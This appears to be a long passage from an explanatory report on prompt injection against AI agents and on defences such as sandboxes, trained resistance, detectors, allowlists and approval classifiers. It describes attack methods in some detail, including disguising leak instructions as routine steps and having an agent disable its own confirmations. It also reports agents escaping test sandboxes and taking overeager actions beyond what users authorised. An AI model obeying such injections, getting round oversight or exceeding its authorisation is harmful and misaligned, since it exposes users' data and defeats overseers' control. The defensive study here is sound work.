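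The only known use of EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to take data from a production system. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak stands out because it needed no click and defeated several safeguards in a row.

The vulnerability records list EchoLeak under the same category as LangChain's calculator, CWE-74, which covers programs that fail to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it. The category fits the link filter well but the email poorly, because the email contained only ordinary sentences, with no special elements to neutralise.

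### Links and images in replies

A chat window can prevent automatic leaks by not loading any image or link that the model wrote. It can display the address as text and let the user decide whether to open it. This doesn't protect a user who clicks without reading, and long addresses are hard to judge.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against the steps of the EchoLeak attack. They expect four to stop the automatic leak: a list of approved addresses, a strict content security policy, a media server that loads only images with signed addresses, and human approval. They expect labels on outside text and a preference for internal sources to fail at this step. They worked from public reports and ran no experiments, but their judgements fit how the attack worked, since data could leave only when the chat window made a request.

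If a site on an approved list forwards requests, it can open a route to every other site, as Microsoft's own service did in EchoLeak. A developer therefore has to check what an approved site does with requests as well as who owns it.

The problem is harder for search assistants because their users want links to outside pages. The model can cite sources by number, and the harness can fill in the addresses from its own search records. This keeps the model from writing private data into an address, although it can still cite the wrong page.

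Similar flaws have continued to appear in Copilot. Microsoft reported an information disclosure flaw in October 2025, which GCVE lists as CVE-2025-59252. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) describes another from March 2026 with the same official summary as EchoLeak, an "AI command injection" that discloses information over a network. Exploiting it requires some action by the user, and its severity score is 7.1. Microsoft has fixed this flaw and knows of no exploitation.

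### Private data in tool-call arguments

Data can also leak through an ordinary tool call. If an outside vendor runs `find_supplier`, everything in the arguments goes to that vendor. The model needs to send only a company name, but its context also contains the invoice, the employee's message and perhaps earlier conversations. If the tool has a notes field, the model might include any of this there, and the user would see only that the search succeeded.

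In August 2026, Dong, Lu and colleagues (*The Claws in Plain Sight*, 2026) tested this by asking five models to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The prompt included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The researchers' policy prohibited sending any of these values, but the tool had fields for them. In most sessions, an untrusted memo in the prompt also falsely stated that the task required them.

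Dong and colleagues define a violation as

*d* is in the context ∧ *d* appears in field *f* ∧ ¬allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*)

where *d* is a piece of data, *s* its source, *p* the purpose of the call and *r* its recipient. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The model may therefore be allowed to read a customer's age, and to call the tool, but not to put the age into that call.

The experiment combined six levels of pressure, from no memo to a supposed order from a compliance lead, with four versions of the privacy rule. Each model had one session per combination, for a total of 120. The table shows how many sessions produced a call with at least one prohibited value.

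| Privacy rule in the prompt | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four values | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them, whatever a memo says | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 8 of 30 |

The strictest rule worked completely for the DeepSeek models and made almost no difference for the Claude models, so a rule tested on one model may fail on another. When a model leaked, it copied an average of 3.25 of the profile's four values.

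Some of these leaks happened without an attacker. Both DeepSeek models leaked in all six of their sessions that had no visible rule, including one that had no memo. An empty field in the schema was enough to cause a leak, which is another reason to offer the model only the fields that a task needs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked most often, in 75.0% of sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, in 20.8%. But the software could extract a call from only 14 of Haiku's 24 replies, and 5 of those 14 (36%) leaked. Haiku's low leak rate may therefore be partly due to its failure to produce readable calls.

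These rates come from one invented task, with only six sessions per model under each rule. The Claude models tested are older than the current ones. The researchers captured the calls without running them, so no data reached an outside service. The study is better evidence that a written rule can fail than of how often agents leak data in practice.

Reading the model's explanations would not have caught many of the leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and a search of their replies found no language about making an exception to the rule. A check has to examine a tool call's arguments before the harness runs the call. Dong and colleagues built a check that compares each argument with the protected values and with the recipient's permissions. In a replay of 12 sessions, it blocked all 12 calls that copied prohibited profile data. In another test on those sessions, it blocked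 9 prohibited calls and let 3 permitted ones through.

This check can recognise exact copies and conversions that a developer has registered, such as "premium" for a certain income, but it would miss a paraphrase. The researchers looked for subtler influence by changing only the income in 60 calls to the DeepSeek models, and the product tier stayed the same every time. When the policy allowed the tier to depend on income, the models chose the expected tier in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect of income.

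### Running code in a sandbox

A typed interpreter is too limited for many jobs. An agent that repairs software or analyses a spreadsheet needs a full programming language, and no check can reliably predict everything a program will do. Developers therefore run such code in a sandbox that restricts what it can access.

A sandbox may be a container, which isolates a program but shares the core of the operating system with other programs, or a virtual machine, which runs its own operating system. Virtual machines usually give stronger isolation but take more memory and start more slowly. In either case, the developer has to decide what to put inside. A program that adds up the Harbour Paper invoice needs only the invoice lines, so it should get a copy of them, no passwords and no network connection, and it should stop after a few seconds. The harness can then delete the whole environment, along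 with anything the program changed.

Restricting a program's access to files and restricting its access to the network protect against different harms. A malicious program cannot steal or delete company files it has no access to. If a program needs confidential files, blocking its network connection still prevents it from sending them out directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's 2026 guidance recommends sandboxes that limit access to networks and internal services, partly for this reason.

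Coding agents often need some network access, for instance to download packages. The developer can allow only certain sites, but if one of them accepts uploads, the agent's code can use it to send data out. Access keys also weaken a sandbox. If the code inside has a key that lets it change the supplier register, the sandbox still protects the computer but doesn't prevent changes to the register.

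Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached real systems from test environments believed to be isolated (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Developers should therefore test whether a sandbox can reach outside addresses before relying on it, and keep monitoring its traffic afterwards.

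A sandbox also does nothing about injections in the program's output, which the harness should treat with the same suspicion as an email.

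## Training models and filters to resist injected instructions

A sandbox or a database account with limited permissions reduces the damage when a model follows a planted instruction, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow one. Developers try to make that less likely by marking outside text, training the model on whose instructions to follow, and screening tool results with a detector. These methods stop most known attacks but do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who revises attacks after seeing how the defended system responds.

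### Marking outside text

The easiest method to apply changes only the prompt. In spotlighting, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2024, the harness marks outside text and tells the model not to take instructions from it. The harness can put a marker before and after an email, insert an unusual character between all its words, or encode the whole text in a form the model can still read. A stranger could write a fake closing marker into the email, but marks between all the words are harder to imitate. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the employee's sentence about the Harbour Paper invoice is the last thing the model reads.

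Both methods work with any model and add little overhead. But the marking is just more text in the context, and it only helps if the model gives more weight to the developer's instruction than to the injected one.

### Training on whose instructions count

Training can make a model more likely to resist injected instructions. In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions rank above the user's and both rank above anything in a tool result. The training data includes examples where these levels conflict. If an email from Harbour Paper asks AI assistants to mention its summer sale, the target reply is the one the model would have given without that line. The data also includes user requests that fit the developer's instructions, such as a request for a shorter answer, because a model that saw only conflicts might learn to ignore users.

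StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the same year, puts instructions and data in separate channels. The harness places the request in one channel and the email in the other, divides them with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the email. The researchers trained a model to answer only the request, using examples with extra instructions planted in the data channel. The method resembles a parameterised query, except that training doesn't guarantee the model will respect the separation.

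SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also shows the model the answer to avoid. Let *x* be an input that contains a planted instruction, *y*⁺ the reply to the user's request, and *y*⁻ the reply that obeys the planted instruction. Training minimises

*L* = −log σ( *β* log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β* log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

where π is the probability of a reply under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the model before training, *β* is a constant that controls how closely the new model stays to the old one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

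At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of the ordinary reply about the payment draft from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of the obedient reply with the summer sale from 0.3 to 0.03. With *β* = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.58. Over 90% of the change inside the brackets comes from making the obedient reply less likely. StruQ's training has no term for the obedient reply, so it lowers that reply's probability only indirectly.

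The training loss covers only the attacks in the training data, so a model can learn to ignore injected instructions that resemble those attacks and still follow ones that look different.

### Injection probes and the base-rate problem

An injection probe checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Many probes are small text classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Anthropic runs probes across many of its products. A developer can add a probe without changing the model and can retrain the probe when a new kind of attack appears.

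Since nearly all tool results are harmless, even an accurate probe will mostly raise false alarms. If a share *b* of results is malicious, and the probe flags a share *d* of the malicious results and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Suppose 1 result in 10,000 is malicious, and the probe catches 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms. In a million results, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless results, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be right. On a test set in which half the items are attacks, 99% of its alarms would be right, so a high score on such a test is a poor guide to daily use. At 1 in 100,000, about the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for injections on web pages, only one alarm in a thousand would be right.

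The probe still catches 95 of the 100 attacks, but it also raises false alarms. If the harness stopped a task at every alarm, false alarms would stop an agent that makes 50 tool calls per task in about 40% of its tasks. Passing each alarm to the user would be little better, since few people would read a warning carefully after 99 false ones.

A harness could instead send only the flagged results to a slower detector. If that detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently, 47% of the remaining alarms would be real attacks, and the pair would still catch 90 of the 100 attacks. Real detectors probably do worse because their errors overlap. Most would flag an article about prompt injection, for example, even if it contains no attack.

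A single probe would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% for half its alarms to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless examples. The share of malicious results also varies between users. It may be near zero for most inboxes and much higher for an accounts department that an attacker has targeted.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most developers of these defences tested them on fixed collections of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of them, Sitawarin, had helped develop StruQ. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output.

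In each round of their automated attacks, a program proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. Some versions searched by keeping and varying the best texts, and others trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks on each defence's test cases.

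| Design | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering with a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hiding a secret test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

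Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, the prompting defences let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks. Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign built for agents, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same test, which the search attack raised to 96%.

The defenses failed in different ways. Spotlighting and sandwiching draw the model's attention to the user's task, so attacks succeeded by presenting the harmful step as something the task required. The trained models often obeyed text that imitated the developer's instructions. Many of the texts that got past the detectors read like routine office rules. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate email, which makes the base-rate problem worse.

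MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call must have come from the tool result, so MELON raises an alarm. The search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked, by finding injected texts that the agent happened to follow only in the first run. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design.

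These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used the original test for each one, and the tests differ. The attackers also had advantages that an outsider would usually lack, such as a large computing budget and access to a detector's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all and did not study the resources needed to beat it. They still consider detectors worth using against unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up most of what an ordinary inbox receives.

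On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against a persistent human one.

### Injections that look like part of the job

An attacker may not need many rounds. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested an agent that had to summarise a web page and held an invented secret it was allowed to send to only one address. The page contained an instruction that would leak the secret if followed. An attack counted only if the agent leaked the secret after reading this page but kept it after reading a clean version.

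GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack in every trial. The researchers then disguised the instruction to leak a secret as a routine technical step. Across eight disguised versions, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and two versions worked every time. The rate also rose sharply for four of the other five models. The exception was a small Mistral model, which had already leaked the secret in 26% of trials with the open wordings.

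The result depended heavily on the exact wording. Five paraphrases of one successful version worked between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But 13 pages written from scratch failed in all 130 trials. A working text is therefore valuable to an attacker, because varying it is much easier than inventing another.

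Removing the confidentiality rule barely changed the results. The open attacks still failed every time, and the success rate of the disguised ones rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. GPT-4o was therefore probably carrying out requests that looked like part of its task and ignoring those that looked like they came from an outsider, rather than weighing each request against the rule. A rule that banned sending the secret in any form reduced the success rate to zero, but with a list of specific forbidden actions and no such general ban, the rate was 48.8%.

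Rahman and Kim also tested SecAlign on a small Llama model. In 20 trials of a standard attack of the kind SecAlign was trained on, the undefended model obeyed every time and the model with SecAlign never did. Against the disguised attacks, the model with SecAlign leaked in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. That difference is too close to the usual variation between runs to show that SecAlign made things worse, but SecAlign clearly did not help. SecAlign was trained on text answers, not tool calls, so this test was harder than its developers had prepared it for.

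GPT-4o-mini did much better as a separate detector. It is a weaker model than GPT-4o and leaked more often as the agent, but when its only job was to look for instructions to transmit a secret, it flagged all 80 disguised pages and no clean ones. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they had told the model what to look for. The test was also far too small to establish the very low false alarm rate that a probe needs.

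The ChatGPT product also resisted the attacks in all 48 valid trials. It may use a different model, a filter or stricter instructions, and the trials could not show which of these explains the resistance. The tested models are old or small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The trials did show that a test with only openly worded attacks can make a model look much safer than it is, and this should hold for current models too.

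### The same coding tests with a stronger attacker

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same thing with current models. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public competition, also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In the coding tests, Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per model.

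Anthropic reports results on the same scenarios for an older version of Shade and a new one that Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attack attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Model | Older attacker | Older, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
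| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the model, and a low rate can rise when someone builds a better attacker.

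Probes cut Opus 5's attack success rate to 18.21%, removing four of every five successful attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For Sonnet 5, probes removed only about a fifth of the successes. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but the attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may be subtler ones that probes also miss. The published tables do not show how often the probes flag harmless results, so readers cannot tell from them how much the probes disrupt legitimate use.

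Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, meaning that it gives the attacker more help than real attackers usually have. Shade trains on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas someone who wants to mislead a company's coding agent usually doesn't know how the company has set it up. Making 200 attempts would also probably attract attention. The high rates therefore come from a stress test and are a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

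However, the test is easier on the newest models in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the later ones. Anthropic does not say whether either version of the attacker trained against the probes, as the search attacks by Nasr and colleagues did against the detectors they faced. An attacker trained against Opus 5 with its probes switched on might do better than 18.21%.

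### How one safeguard weakened another

In July, two months before the release of Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported much lower rates for Opus 5 on these coding scenarios, at 0.56% without probes and 0.18% with them. That test measured Opus 5 alone, while the later figure of 2.68% also counted requests that another safeguard had passed to an older model, so the increase does not mean that Opus 5 had become easier to mislead.

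That safeguard is a cybersecurity classifier meant to stop people from using Anthropic's strongest models for hacking. When it flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Opus 4.8 is less useful to a hacker than Opus 5, but it is also easier to mislead. In July, the older attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against it. In the later test, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the valid requests sent to Opus 5. If both models had kept their July rates, the combined success rate would have been about 4.2%, so the fallback alone could account for the rise to 2.68%.

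The effect was stronger for Fable 5.1. With the older attacker, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, served 95% of the valid requests, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 served about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, so attacks succeeded in roughly 89% of the requests that Opus 4.8 served.

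The attack itself may cause the switch. An injected instruction to steal a login key from a code repository resembles a request for help with hacking, so the misuse classifier may flag it. If it does, the request goes to the model that is more likely to follow the instruction, which makes the agent less safe even though each part works as its developers intended.

All 2,826 attacks on Fable 5.1 failed in these tests, but this is weaker evidence than it would normally be because the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered. Most of the attacks that looked most like hacking went to a fallback model instead, so we can't tell from the test whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. The stronger attacker did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly, so the fallback explains only part of the attack success rate for those models.

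On Gray Swan's benchmark of predetermined attacks, the success rate was nearly the same whether the fallback model answered (0.06%) or Fable 5.1 did (0.07%). Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.7 also used attacks prepared in advance, but those attacks succeeded more often after a fallback. Without safeguards against injection, attempts that fell back to an older model made up about 16% of the total but 21 of the 29 successes.

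Refusing flagged requests would close this gap, but programmers doing legitimate security work would get no help. A developer could choose a fallback model for its resistance to injection as well as its limited hacking ability. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact, and in the meantime the probes cover part of the gap because they inspect tool results whichever model answers.

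### Agents that work through a screen

The results are better for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases, and two of the 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, one of them through the fallback model. That number was the same with and without probes. Attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with extended reasoning and 3.57% without it, so reasoning seems to help here. In coding, however, the stronger attacker did slightly better against Opus 5 with reasoning on.

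Earlier models were far more vulnerable than Fable 5.1. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in this kind of work. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases (11 of 14) without safeguards and 57.1% (8 of 14) with them, compared with 2 of 14 for Fable 5.1.

The same February card reported a 0% attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. By July, the attacker succeeded against a later model, Opus 4.8, in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The attacks or the scenarios had probably become harder. The Fable 5.1 card reports results against a stronger attacker only for coding, so its low rates for computer use may not last either.

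Resisting injected instructions does not seem to require the largest model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in both coding and computer use. It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in computer use.

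### Text that users paste in

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. But the model is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card as calling this a regression from Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

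An employee who copies the Harbour Paper email into the chat and asks for a summary creates this situation. If the assistant had fetched the email with `read_email`, the text would have arrived as a tool result, which a model trained to rank its inputs by authority ranks low. Pasted text is part of the user's message and carries the user's authority. Training a model to distrust tool results therefore gives no protection here, and training it to follow users closely might make the problem worse, though Anthropic's summary does not give a cause.

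A probe that inspects only tool results would miss pasted text too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, recommends marking pasted text in user messages. This is the idea behind spotlighting, so it should help against careless or crude attacks, but less against someone who tests attacks against the marking. It also depends on the application being able to identify which part of a message the user pasted. A chat program can record this when the user pastes the text, but a company that receives finished messages through an interface usually cannot.

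### Whether a complete fix is possible

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. The centre therefore advised developers to make attacks less likely and limit their consequences.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that month while describing its defences for a browser agent. It compared injection to scams and social engineering, which people have never eliminated either. It had used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, then trained the agent on the attacks this attacker found. Google DeepMind had described a similar cycle of automated attacks and further training for Gemini earlier that year. Training on newly found attacks is more promising than training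 on a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, the only adversarial training that gave meaningful robustness searched for new attacks during training, and even that protected only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

Optimists point to how fast the rates have fallen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with extra safeguards, and contrasted this result with OpenAI's statement. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other test scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the next model as even more resistant.

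Other companies have not all improved at that pace. On the version of Gray Swan's benchmark that Anthropic used in July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The fall in attack rates is therefore best documented for Anthropic's models, largely in Anthropic's own reports.

The National Cyber Security Centre's argument and Cherny's claim can both be true. The Centre's argument is about whether protection can be guaranteed, while Cherny's claim is about how hard an attack has become. Spam filters are similar in that they work very well, but nobody expects them to be perfect. Testing can't establish a guarantee, because failing to find a working attack doesn't prove that none exists.

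They do disagree about how much a developer can rely on a low rate. The strongest argument for relying on it is that most real injections are crude, and current models ignore nearly all of those. An attacker who has to spend weeks on each target will often choose an easier one. The argument against is that attackers can easily copy and vary a working attack, as Rahman and Kim found, and can choose when to strike. Opus 5's results favour caution. Its rate in July was 0.56%, but the stronger version of Shade later succeeded in every coding scenario, even with probes switched on.

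Human attackers could change these results again. Anthropic's earlier system cards included a live bug bounty that paid people to attack the latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the July card appeared. The existing evidence is probably good enough for an assistant that summarises newsletters, but a developer whose assistant prepares payments should assume that someone will eventually write an email with injected instructions that the model follows.

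## Limiting what a misled model can do

A developer who expects an email to mislead the model eventually can still limit the damage. The invoice assistant can act only through tool calls, which ordinary software runs, so the harness, the bank or the operating system can block a call regardless of why the model made it. These defences don't have to recognise an attack, but each restriction also prevents some work that users want.

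### Narrow credentials and allowlists

The simplest restriction is a login with few permissions. If the bank gives the harness a token that can create payment drafts but not release them, the bank rejects any instruction to release one. The wording of an email can't change that, because the bank's software never reads the email.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this approach in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs. The machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. Users can also share a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files in it but not delete them.

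An allowlist is the set of tools, files or network addresses an agent may use. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. Outsiders reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

Anthropic now describes an entry on a list of approved addresses as a "capability grant", because approving an address approves everything a program can do there. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

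### Rules on each call

Credentials usually stay the same from one task to the next, but the right limits depend on the task. For the Harbour Paper invoice, a rule in plain language could be:

> The assistant may prepare one payment draft, for the total the calculator returned, to the account the supplier register lists for Harbour Paper.

A short program can enforce this without interpreting the email. It counts the drafts and checks the amount and account against the values the two tools returned.

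Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a model write the rules from the user's request and update them as the agent learned more. An ordinary program then blocks any tool call that the current rules don't allow.

The updates are a weak point, because the model that proposes them reads tool results. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

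*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other update needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, makes the comparison, so an injected instruction can't influence it.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another test set. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

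Shrinking the set of allowed calls can remove the right ones. Suppose the first policy for the invoice allows `prepare_payment` with any account, because nobody has looked up the number yet. If a false account number in the email misleads the model that writes the policy updates, the model may limit payments to that account. This update only removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval. A developer can prevent this with a permanent rule that the account must match the register.

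Rules on tool calls also don't protect the agent's reply, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out about Progent. An email could still make the assistant mention a summer sale or tell the employee that an unpaid invoice has been settled.

ClawGuard, the defence by Zhao and colleagues, checks each tool call against rules the user has confirmed. It fixes the rules for a task before the agent runs any tool, so outside text can't shape them. For each call, it examines the commands, file paths and network addresses. It blocks the call if any of them is on the forbidden list, runs it if all are on the permitted list, and otherwise asks the user.

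A rule written as soon as the employee asks for the payment can't include the account number, because the request doesn't contain it. The rule has to refer to the register, accept any account or leave the decision to the user.

### What the person approving sees

In the invoice example, a person in finance approves each draft, but can notice a changed account only if the screen shows it, ideally next to the one in the register. The harness should take the draft's account details from the tool call itself, because a misled model could leave them out of its summary.

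Even a good approval screen offers little protection if the user approves out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

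The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But the low stakes don't easily explain why the refusal rate fell during a session, since they stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also ran the study while it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check.

People seem to be more attentive when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some users probably rejected a plan because they preferred another one, not because they caught a mistake.

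Many users skip some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. A sandbox can reduce prompts more safely. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts in a sandbox that confined its changes to the project folder and blocked network access by default.

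### What approval cannot catch

Some attacks take effect before the user is asked for permission. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user to agree before applying the project's settings.

An attack can also switch off approval prompts. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot through which text in a file could lead the agent to disable its own command confirmation. The agent then ran a command the attacker had chosen. Agents should therefore not be able to change the settings that control approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch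 off Claude Code's prompts, and if the file contains such a setting, the session starts in manual mode.

Approval also fails when the attacker has deceived the user. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this by sending an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that would send login credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and when the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

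The instruction came from the user, so a check on whether the user wanted the action was unlikely to detect the theft. Blocking the outgoing connection or denying the agent access to the credentials would still have stopped it.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most of the approval decisions. The mode pairs injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous calls. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that newer versions start in it on every plan.

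When a tool result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to it before the agent reads it. The classifier checks the actions the agent then attempts. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes outside the project go through this check unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them. Reading files and editing files inside the project skip it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An injected instruction in a web page therefore doesn't reach it directly, and the classifier doesn't receive a misled agent's claim that the user had already agreed. However, it also can't determine where a value in a tool call came from. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never named a job, the agent could have found the number in a search result or invented it.

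A fast first stage outputs only whether to block a call, and a slower second stage reasons about the calls the first one flags. Anthropic tested both stages on real calls by its employees and on two sets of dangerous calls.

| Result | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False rejects, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False accepts, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False accepts, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

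In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage removes about 95% of the false rejects but lets more of the dangerous calls through.

The 17% figure represents about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's shared history.

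Wrongly blocking an action does limited harm because the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode refers the decision to the user.

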